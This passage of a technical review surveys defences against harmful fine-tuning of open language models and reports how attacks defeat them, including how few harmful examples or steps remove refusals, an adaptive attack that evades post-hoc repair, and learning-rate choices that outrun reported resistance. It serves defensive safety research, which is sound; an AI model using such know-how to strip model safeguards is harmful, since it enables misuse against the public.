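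Neither *SafeLoRA* nor *AsFT* was reliable in the tests by Wang and colleagues. After fine-tuning on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the harmful-response rate on HarmBench with *SafeLoRA* was 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B but 57.0% for Gemma-2-9B. With *AsFT*, the rate was 7.0% for a one-billion-weight Llama model and 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraints on weights alone are too narrow because they do not account for how changes in the weights affect the activations.

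### Smaller steps and averaged weights

Much of the accidental damage may come from poor training settings. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Dolly data and measured how often it answered AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. The rate was 16.0% with the usual settings and 4.6% after they tuned the learning rate, batch size and related settings. The tuned settings also slightly improved performance on a test of general conversation.

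They then tried averaging the weights during training. After each gradient step, the method updates

θ̄ₜ = η · θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) · θₜ

where θₜ is the latest set of weights and θ̄ₜ the running average, which starts from the original model. This cut the rate to 2.7% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 3.1% on Alpaca. On the data that gave the model an obedient identity, it cut the rate from 45.8% to zero.

The formula alone doesn't explain such a large effect. At η = 0.25, the original weights make up less than one millionth of the average after 10 steps, so the average should soon be almost identical to the latest weights. The paper also describes the method as applying the average to the original model's parameters. Mixing in the original parameters at every step would keep the model much closer to the original, and would fit the results better. The two procedures are the same on the first step, which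 both shorten by a quarter.

Kim and colleagues compared averaging with several other methods on Dolly. The quality score runs from 1 to 10 and measures general conversation.

| Method | Answers without a refusal phrase | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 16.0% | 4.46 |
| Penalty on squared distance from the original weights | 14.4% | 3.81 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 4.8% | 4.30 |
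| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 |
| Averaged weights | 2.7% | 4.33 |

A-GEM, an older relative of SafeGrad, projects each gradient so that it doesn't conflict with stored safety examples. It gave the lowest rate but also reduced quality. The squared-distance penalty, the simplest way to discourage drift, barely worked. It treats all weights alike, though the great majority have little to do with refusals.

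Averaging gave less protection against prompt attacks. After fine-tuning on Dolly with averaged weights, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 37.3% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 57.5% after standard training. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate fell only from 83.1% to 70.6%.

The researchers didn't test averaging against training on harmful questions and answers. If averaging behaves as the warm-up did on Llama-2, it would not stop such an attack. Gentler training is a sensible default for honest customers, but it may not protect the model from an attacker.

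### Constraining the words that signal safety

Wang and colleagues restricted the KL penalty to the 50 tokens they had identified as most typical of safe answers. Their method, PACT, adds three times this penalty to the ordinary loss at each position. It gives more weight to tokens that safety training had promoted more strongly. The penalty does not apply to the rest of the vocabulary, so the model can still learn the customer's task.

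An ordinary reference model is a poor guide when the training answer is harmful. It predicts each next token from the harmful text so far, and a model with shallow safety alignment tends to continue such text. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the same frozen model makes from the answer so far without the customer's prompt.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers added them one at a time while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news classification with 10% harmful data:

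| Penalty | Harmful-response rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Restricted to 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With extra weight on the most typical | 51.5% |
| With predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% |
| With that correction fading at later positions | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for only four points of the improvement, while the better reference accounts for 41. The last change slightly raised the rate on HarmBench, but it lowered the rate on another benchmark and improved accuracy a little.

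On the same model, PACT's rates were 20.5% with film reviews as the harmless task and 29.5% with mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics was 80.9%, compared with 81.7% for standard training. With mathematics as the harmless task, PACT's rates were 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B. These rates are much lower than those of the constrained loss in the same tests, though Qwen's remained well above the 7.0% it had before fine-tuning.

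PACT slightly reduces accuracy for honest customers. When the news data contained no harmful examples, standard training left Qwen's harmful-response rate at 8.0%, close to where it began. PACT lowered that rate to 6.0% but also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, PACT can affect the first step. Its target gives extra weight to the most typical safety tokens and comes partly from predictions made without the prompt, so it differs from the starting model's predictions. The penalty's gradient is therefore generally nonzero at the start. Nobody has measured how much protection this gives after a single step.

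### Filtering examples by their gradients

GradShield, a screening method from Hu and colleagues, tries to remove dangerous examples before the model trains on them. It scores each example by how much a small gradient step on it would weaken refusals. It computes all the scores with the original model and needs only one harmful request to do so.

The score therefore estimates what a first step would do. To justify using it for a whole training run, Hu and colleagues prove that the harm from including one example equals the learning rate η times the example's average score along the run, plus an error of order nη², where n is the number of steps. The approximation gets worse with more or larger steps, and scoring only on the original model adds a further approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

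In practice, a provider first fine-tunes on all the data and runs a safety test. Only if the model fails does the provider score the examples, fit a statistical model to the scores to choose a cut-off, remove the examples that score above it, and train again from the original model.

The table compares this penalty with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each case, the training data combined 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that were either openly harmful or designed to give the model an obedient identity.

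| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Obedient identity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 29% |
| Llama-Guard as a filter | 7% | 53% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 93% | 8% |
| SafeLoRA | 99% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Llama-Guard did well on the openly harmful data but much worse on the identity data, which contain little that looks harmful. OpenAI's filter and the safety examples did better on the identity data, but the safety examples did almost nothing against the openly harmful data. GradShield did well on both, though it wasn't always best. On a milder set of toxic conversations, it lowered the harmful-response rate from 16% to 6%, while mixing in safety examples lowered it to zero.

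The method also helped when the data was heavily contaminated. When half of 1,000 examples were harmful, the rate was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after two. When 90% were harmful, the rate was 95% after one round and 25% after two.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, which adds 25% to a typical four-pass job, not counting retraining. A dataset that fails the first test needs scoring and up to four more passes, bringing the total to as much as a little over twice the usual work. Clean datasets need only the safety test.

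GradShield relies entirely on that test. Hu and colleagues assume it measures safety accurately and exclude attacks designed to pass it, such as hidden triggers. The constrained loss doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem first, and it had some success against a hidden trigger on Llama-2.

### Choosing a method, and who can use one

SafeGrad, PACT and GradShield each beat the older methods in their own paper, but none of the papers compares the three with one another. The rates below come from different models, data and judges, so they show how much each method improved on undefended training but can't be used to rank the methods.

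| Method | Harmful data in the test | No defence | With defence | Effect on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained loss with warm-up | 100% | 88.9% | 4.6% | Only through the warm-up |
| Safety examples mixed in | 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | Yes, if the first batch includes any |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | 25% | 53.8% | 4.2% | None |
| Averaged weights | None | 16.0% | 2.7% | Slightly shorter step |
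| PACT | 10% | 95.0% | 13.5% | Yes |
| GradShield | 9% | 98% | 1% | Yes, by removing examples |

Some of these methods could work together, since GradShield acts before training and PACT acts during it. A provider can also easily add a lower learning rate or a warm-up to either. A warm-up also protects against very short jobs, as long as it applies to every job and the customer can't switch it off.

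Whether these methods help depends on who runs the training. A provider that keeps the weights can require a particular loss, retain a reference model and reject data. It loses much of that control if it lets customers write their own loss or decide when to apply each update. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore these methods and use ordinary fine-tuning. Honest users of open models can still adopt them to avoid weakening refusals by accident, though careful training settings may be enough for that.

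## Freezing layers and repairing a model afterwards

The constrained losses let every weight change. A provider can instead freeze part of the model, so that training on a customer's data cannot change those weights. This would be a strong defence if an attack could remove refusals only by changing a few particular layers. In October 2026 Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models, and the attack usually succeeded through whichever layers they left trainable.

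Each model was fine-tuned with LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful examples, in three passes with batches of four, so five examples took about six gradient steps and 100 took 75. With no layers frozen, five examples were enough to cut refusals to 20% or less on Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B (a Llama variant) needed 25 examples.

### Finding the layer where refusals return

To decide which layers to freeze, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token, and let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this at other layers.

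If copying at a layer restores refusals, the layers above it can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input, so the damage that matters lies at or below that layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, copying at layer 12 restored refusals on at most 5% of harmful requests. Copying at layer 15 restored them on 77% to 91%, and at layer 18 on 90% to 93%, close to the original model's rate. The researchers define the transition as the first measured layer at which copying restores at least half of the possible refusals. It was at layer 15 in these runs and at about layer 17 in a separate set of runs.

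Copying in activations from a harmless request restored refusals on at most 10% of requests, so the intervention doesn't produce refusals simply by disrupting the model.

### Freezing the layers below the transition

The researchers then froze every layer up to about the transition and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. They used Llama-Guard to classify answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives ranges over three training runs.

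| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
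| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing preserved almost no refusals on any of the six models. When Lee and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on the attacked Llama model, the transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to layer 29 or 30, while freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at layer 15. The damage had therefore appeared in the middle layers only because training could change them.

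The formula for the log-odds gap between refusing and complying helps explain this because it adds up the effects of changes in all the weights. Freezing some weights removes their terms from the sum, but the remaining weights can compensate by changing more. As the researchers froze more of the Llama model, the average change in each matrix still being trained rose to 1.57 times what it was in the unrestricted attack.

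An earlier defence, SPPFT, freezes a band of middle layers during fine-tuning. Its developers tested it on ordinary data and hidden triggers. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on plainly harmful examples, refusals fell to between 0% and 19% on the four models for which the developers had published bands. Freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

Training a single layer can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. With everything frozen except the last layer, the attack cut refusals to 13% or less on four of the six models. The two OLMo models kept 66% to 96% of their refusals, so freezing all but one layer did work for them. But a provider that allows changes to only one layer probably also limits what honest customers can teach the model.

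### How many harmful examples it takes

Freezing worked much better against small numbers of harmful examples. The last column of the next table is a control in which Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, early layers frozen | Refusals, late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
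| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the early layers preserved refusals with ten fine-tuning examples but not with 25. On OLMo-2-7B, it still worked with 25. On Yi, it hardly mattered which layers were frozen, so the benefit may have come simply from training fewer weights.

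The batch size and number of passes were fixed, so runs with more examples also took more gradient steps. Going from 10 to 25 examples raised the number of steps from about 9 to about 21. The experiment doesn't show whether the defence fails because of the extra examples or the extra steps.

Harmful examples are more likely to reach a provider mixed into a useful dataset, so Lee and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples of which only some were harmful:

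| Harmful share | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, 18 layers frozen | Unsafe answers, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 64–86% |

When 5% of the examples were harmful, the frozen model kept most of its refusals and still achieved nearly nine-tenths of the usual improvement on the customer's task, measured by how well it predicted reference answers. Freezing could therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident. But an attacker can include more, and the published results show roughly how many are enough.

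The percentages may not hold for larger datasets, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. Five percent of 100 examples is five, and Llama-3.1-8B had also withstood five harmful examples on their own. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, 1% harmful content in a dataset of 10,000 would be far more than the frozen model could withstand, because it amounts to 100 examples.

### Fewer unsafe answers without more refusals

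The partly frozen models refused almost nothing after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but they gave fewer unsafe answers than models attacked with no frozen layers. The reduction was small for Llama-3.1-8B and large for OLMo-2-13B. Freezing late layers as a control produced almost no reduction.

The frozen models still gave intelligible answers. Among 1,800 of them, 30% contained no recognised refusal but were rated safe, up from 7% with nothing frozen. Two-thirds of these answers included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Typically, the model repeated the request and then added that it was illegal or unkind, which gives an attacker nothing useful.

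The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-14B with only its last layer trainable. It refused 7% to 10% of requests but gave unsafe answers to no more than 3%. The defence had mostly worked, but it would look like a failure if judged by refusals alone. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a 2026 paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, recommends reporting both measures, since a model can also keep refusing many requests while its other answers become more harmful.

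For most of the models in the main test, the defence looks more effective under a better measure but still fails. In nearly every run, at least half of the answers were still unsafe, compared with 0% to 9% before the attack.

### Deleting the largest parts of the update

A provider can also let the training finish and then repair the model. Lee and colleagues did this by deleting part of the change in the weights. A rank-16 LoRA update to one weight matrix is a sum of at most 16 simple pieces,

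ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

where each u and v is a direction of length 1 and the numbers σ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. The repair deletes the first two pieces and keeps the other 14. It needs no training and no knowledge of the attacker's data.

After short attacks that changed only the attention weights, this repair restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models. Deleting two random directions instead never raised the rate above 26%. Across 12 attacked models, the repaired versions refused only 0.8% of harmless test prompts, so they hadn't simply become overcautious.

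The repair worked less well after longer training. For this test, the researchers attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples and also trained the other main weight matrices in each layer.

| Passes | Gradient steps | Refusals after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 85% |
| 2 | 50 | 79% |
| 3 | 75 | 71% |
| 5 | 125 | 41% |
| 8 | 200 | 34% |

The two largest pieces made up 50% of the update's squared size after one pass and 61% after eight passes, so the update had not become more spread out. But its average size had more than tripled, from 0.202 to 0.697. By a rough calculation, the part the repair did not remove also tripled, which may have been enough to keep the model from refusing.

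An attacker who knows about the repair can defeat it by spreading the damage more evenly over the available directions. After such an attack, deleting the top two directions restored no refusals, and 94% to 98% of answers remained unsafe. A detector for unusually even updates caught all three attacks of this kind, but it missed the other 11 attacks that the repair failed to fix, ten of which were ordinary fine-tuning runs.

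Repairing an update is worthwhile only if it also contains something useful, because a provider can discard a purely harmful one. In mixed datasets, deleting the top four directions restored refusals to at least 98% in all nine runs. It's less clear how much the models retained of what they learned for the customer's task. With the smallest deletion that restored refusals, they kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in writing answers that overlapped with the reference answers.

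### Repair with one safety example

A damaged model can also be repaired with a second, very short round of fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues damaged five models and then trained each open model on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. They made ten passes over that one example, which amounts to ten gradient steps, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. OpenAI's service requires at least ten examples, so they used ten for GPT-4.1.

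The table gives harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair worked just as well on Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples, cutting the rate from 99.4% to zero. When the harmful examples were mixed with mathematics problems, the model's mathematics accuracy stayed at 84.7%. But tests of ability do not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests, which is a risk when a repaired model becomes safer than the original.

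The researchers chose the single example from 256 candidates. Their search compared the repaired model's predictions with the original model's on harmful requests and with the fine-tuned model's on the customer's task. Refusals of vaguely worded harmful requests worked best, cutting Llama-2's rate to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware left the rate at 16.4%, but even that removed most of the damage.

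These results seem to conflict with Yi and colleagues' finding that mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples gave little protection when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful. The timing probably explains the difference. When safety and harmful examples are in the same dataset, the harmful ones keep weakening the refusals until training ends. A later repair includes no harmful examples to counteract the safety training.

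### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick repair to the gradient of a refusal, which is concentrated in a few directions. They broke this gradient into pieces, as Lee and colleagues did with the update, and measured how much of its squared size the largest k pieces held:

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is the total number of pieces. The largest 20 held 86% to 95% in the four open models, whose weight matrices have thousands of dimensions.

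This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any short text produces a gradient of this kind. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the gradient from one text is

G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Each token adds one piece, so a text of 40 tokens can't produce more than 40 pieces, whether it's a refusal or a recipe.

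*When Safety Routing Breaks* made a fairer comparison, using 100 refusals and 100 answers to science questions. It measured how sensitive each set was to changes in the weights. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals and 27% for the science answers. The sensitivity of refusals is therefore more concentrated, perhaps partly because their wording is so similar.

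Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable step size η, each step of plain gradient descent shrinks the remaining loss by at least a fixed factor:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≤ (1 − μη) · (L(θₜ) − L*)

L* is the lowest achievable loss, and μ describes how steep the loss surface is. How small η must be depends on the number of important directions in the surface's curvature rather than the number of weights, so a large model need not take longer to repair than a small one. In practice, the repair took no more than ten passes on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. But the theorem concerns only the loss on the safety example, so it doesn't explain why learning one refusal restores hundreds of others. That probably happens because refusals of different requests begin in the same way and rely on many of the same weights.

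### Repair without training

In November 2026 Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, described a repair that edits the weights directly. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original model and changes weight matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W

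Π keeps the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the edit. If the layer used to output h, it now outputs

h + α · (rᵀΠh) · r

The edit therefore amplifies an existing refusal signal. Harmless requests should produce little of this signal, so the model's responses to them should hardly change.

The researchers tested SPECTRA on five public models that other developers had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial data. The table gives harmful-response rates before and after the repair.

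| Model | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

SPECTRA increased refusals of harmless instructions by at most 1.3 percentage points. It worked much better on the Gemma models than on Llama-2, and the researchers had to tune its strength for each model.

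These models had not undergone a fine-tuning attack. Four of the five still refused at least 99% of ordinary harmful requests before the repair, so SPECTRA mostly made them harder to attack with prompts. It might do less for a model trained on harmful examples. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to the activations of such models, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 37% of harmful requests. A Qwen model reached 98%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

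### Do quick damage and quick repair have the same cause?

The worked example on Llama-2 suggests that the same arithmetic that helped the attack might also help the repair. If an attack swaps the two tokens' probabilities, so that the refusing token falls from 0.96 to 0.03, the gradient on that token's logit rises from 0.04 to 0.97.

Evidence also suggests that the model does not have to relearn which requests to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* converted the activations at each layer into scores for refusing and complying words. In the safe model, the refusing score overtook the complying score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusing score still rose through those layers, but the complying score rose earlier and ended higher. The paper also found that a few safety examples restored refusals, as one would expect if the refusal signal had survived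 and only needed to become dominant again.

Restoring a model's refusals can take different methods and more data than removing them. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods for both tasks. ORPO worked best for removing refusals, while direct preference optimisation worked best for restoring them, though it somewhat reduced general ability. With LoRA, 13 harmful examples seriously damaged three of the four models, whereas hundreds of safety examples gave only a partial repair. The attack and the repair used different kinds of data, which may explain some of the difference.

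This study also ran several rounds of attack and repair on the same models. With each round, both attack and repair became harder, and the models' general ability declined. Zhang, He and colleagues report no second fine-tuning attack on the models they repaired with one example. Chhabra and colleagues tested theirs only against prompts and changes to how the software picks each token, which leave the weights unchanged. It's therefore unknown whether refusals restored in ten steps would survive another ten steps on harmful data.

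Related results are not encouraging. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* reports that a model repaired with the paper's recovery method still gave harmful answers under 44.5% of prefilling attacks. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers added safety to Llama 3 8B models through later fine-tuning, then trained them on 400 harmless conversations. One model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and another's rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's safety-trained version stayed at 0.12 after the same training, so safety added late may be easier to remove than safety added by the original developer. A provider could repeat a ten-step repair after every fine-tuning job, but not once a customer has the weights.

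## Models hardened before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the only protection that comes with the model is what the developer trained into those weights. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that keep refusing even after someone fine-tunes them to comply.

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a safety loss L(θ), which is low when the model assigns high probability to refusals. Hardening adjusts θ to lower L(A(θ)), the same loss measured after an attack A has changed the weights. The developer must also keep the model useful, including for honest users who want to fine-tune it. The attacker has the advantage of choosing A after seeing θ.

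### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, one of the most widely tested methods, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives TAR's settings for training refusals. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 64 gradient steps. Every four steps, the developer computes the gradient that would make the copy refuse again. The developer applies these gradients to the original model, together with one that preserves general ability, then discards the copy and starts over. The simulated attacks use three learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

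Applying the copy's gradient to the original model is a shortcut. Suppose the attack is a single step of plain gradient descent with step size α, which produces the weights θ₁. The exact gradient of the safety loss after the attack, with respect to the weights before it, is

(I − αH) · ∇L(θ₁)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss. The shortcut drops αH. The error is small for one short step, but a longer attack multiplies in another factor of this kind at every step.

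Booster rehearses only one step. As *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* sets out, it computes the gradient g of the loss on harmful answers, takes a step of fixed length ε to

θ̃ = θ − ε · g/|g|

and computes the harmful gradient again there, as g̃. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with

s + λ · (g − g̃)

where s is the ordinary safety gradient and λ sets the strength of the defence. The added term penalises the amount by which the harmful loss falls over the simulated step, which is roughly ε|g|. Booster therefore favours weights at which harmful data produces a small gradient. The fragile models built by Bakman and colleagues are the opposite case, since even harmless data gives them a large and well-aimed one.

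A refusing model can reduce this gradient only to a limited extent. When the model firmly refuses, the gradient on the complying token's logit is always large, so Booster can only reduce how strongly the weights influence that logit. Harmless fine-tuning relies on many of the same weights, so strong protection may also make a model harder to adapt.

Vaccine disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. For each attention layer, it finds the small change in the output that would raise the safety loss fastest, adds it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This should help if fine-tuning weakens refusals by shifting the activations slightly.

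### Disrupting harmful representations

A second group of methods tries to leave an attacker with less to work with. Circuit breakers, also known as representation rerouting, compare the activations h(x) of the model in training with the activations h₀(x) of a frozen copy. In outline, the loss is

max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + |h(z) − h₀(z)|

where x is a harmful text and z a harmless one. The first term pushes the activations on harmful text away from their old direction until the two are at right angles. The second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. If the model starts to write something harmful, its later layers receive input that they can't use, and the answer usually breaks down.

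Representation noising goes further and trains the model's activations on harmful text to resemble Gaussian noise. The activations would then carry little information about the request, so fine-tuning should have trouble linking particular requests to particular answers.

But both methods leave the earlier layers trainable, and an attacker can use those layers to rebuild a useful signal. In the biology experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering restored most of the lost knowledge in models treated with either method. Those models had undergone unlearning, but the result suggests that refusals hardened in the same way may also be vulnerable.

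### TamperBench

Each defence came with its own tests, so the results were hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test them all the same way. They released it in February 2026 and presented it at the KDD conference in August. Its main experiment covered 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. Five of these were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' developers.

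The researchers tested each model against nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one shifted its internal representations. The researchers ran 40 trials of each attack on each model with different training settings, 7,560 in all. Varying the settings matters because a defence may hold at one learning rate and fail at another, and an attacker with the weights can try as many as they like.

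From each set of 40 trials, they considered only those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%, and kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without that limit, the search tends to pick badly damaged models, such as the version of Qwen3-8B that lost about 41 points. Such a model may comply with any request, but its advice is unlikely to be useful.

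The limit is not very precise. It allows a model that scores 45% to drop 4.5 points, and sampling error on the 560 questions is about four points either way, although asking the same questions each time should reduce this. The limit also compares each model only with itself before the attack, so a model that the defence has already ruined can pass easily. A low harm score therefore means little unless the model's starting ability is also known.

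All 21 models reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning was the most severe type of attack, and one version of it gave the highest score on 14 of the models. But its average of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning on harmful data, so an attacker gained little from using the specialised method.

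Larger models were no safer in a smaller experiment with 30 trials per attack. LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.83.

### What hardening achieved and what it cost

Among the five hardened Llama models, TAR reduced the highest harm score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. However, its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss was due to formatting, since the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. When a judge model accepted answers in any form, the score rose only to 0.24.

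This makes the improvement of 0.12 hard to interpret. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a less able model could score lower without being any more inclined to refuse. The size of the improvement also depends on the scorer. With a small model trained to give StrongREJECT scores, TAR averaged 0.41 over the harmful attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, an improvement of 0.35.

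CRL extends circuit breakers by training the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. It preserved the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, with a worst-case score of 0.87. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings the original papers recommended. Booster, CRL and two others left the average within 0.04 of its undefended value on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and made no difference on the other two.

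T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine) and CTRL (which rewrites the safety data) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, below the roughly 0.1 expected from guessing. After the attacks, the models' average harm scores were still at least 0.70. The attacks may have restored some of the lost ability, but a high StrongREJECT score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ordinary training on CTRL's data mix did just as much damage, so the data or the training settings may be responsible rather than the method.

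In the February abstract of their paper, Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence. In the conference version, they dropped that claim and found current defences largely unsuccessful.

### A weaker attack

Some of these defences were designed for a milder threat, such as a few harmful examples hidden in a customer's dataset. To test them more fairly, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to at most 64 gradient steps, with 2% harmful data. They tuned each defence against the strongest attack within these limits, then let the attacker search again for the strongest attack on the tuned defence.

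| Model | Defence | Harm score, undefended | Harm score, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The result for Qwen3-8B is the best in the study and suggests that Booster can protect at least some models from light contamination. Tuning usually also reduced the loss of general ability. But under the full LoRA attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher.

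Despite its 64 steps, the weak attack trains the model on few harmful examples. With batches of 16, for instance, 2% harmful data would come to about 20 examples in total, whereas the six-step attack on Llama-2 used 64 in every step. An attacker has no reason to stay within the weaker limits, though an honest company fine-tuning an open model might well do so.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

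Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that when outside researchers attack such models, the best resist only several hundred steps. It also finds that attackers can consistently undo leading methods of safety fine-tuning and unlearning within dozens of steps.

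Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attack. With Adam, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ can move each weight by at most about 0.001, and so can 50 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who tests only the lower rate could truthfully report resistance to 1,000 steps, even if an attacker could remove the model's refusals in 50 steps at the higher rate.

The share of harmful data has a similar effect. The standard test in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* runs for 2,000 steps, but with batches of four and 20% harmful data. The model therefore trains on a harmful example about 1,600 times, as many as in 25 batches of 64 harmful examples.

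Developers also tend to test a defence against the same kind of attack they trained it to resist. Many defences were designed for LoRA, which changes few weights, and do worse when an attacker trains all the weights. Outside testers will look for attacks the developer didn't try. In TamperBench, for example, Booster looks excellent against one attack and useless against another.

### Scoring the whole training run

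Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, so a defence that fails at step 50 gets the same result as one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, score the whole run instead. At step t they compute

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

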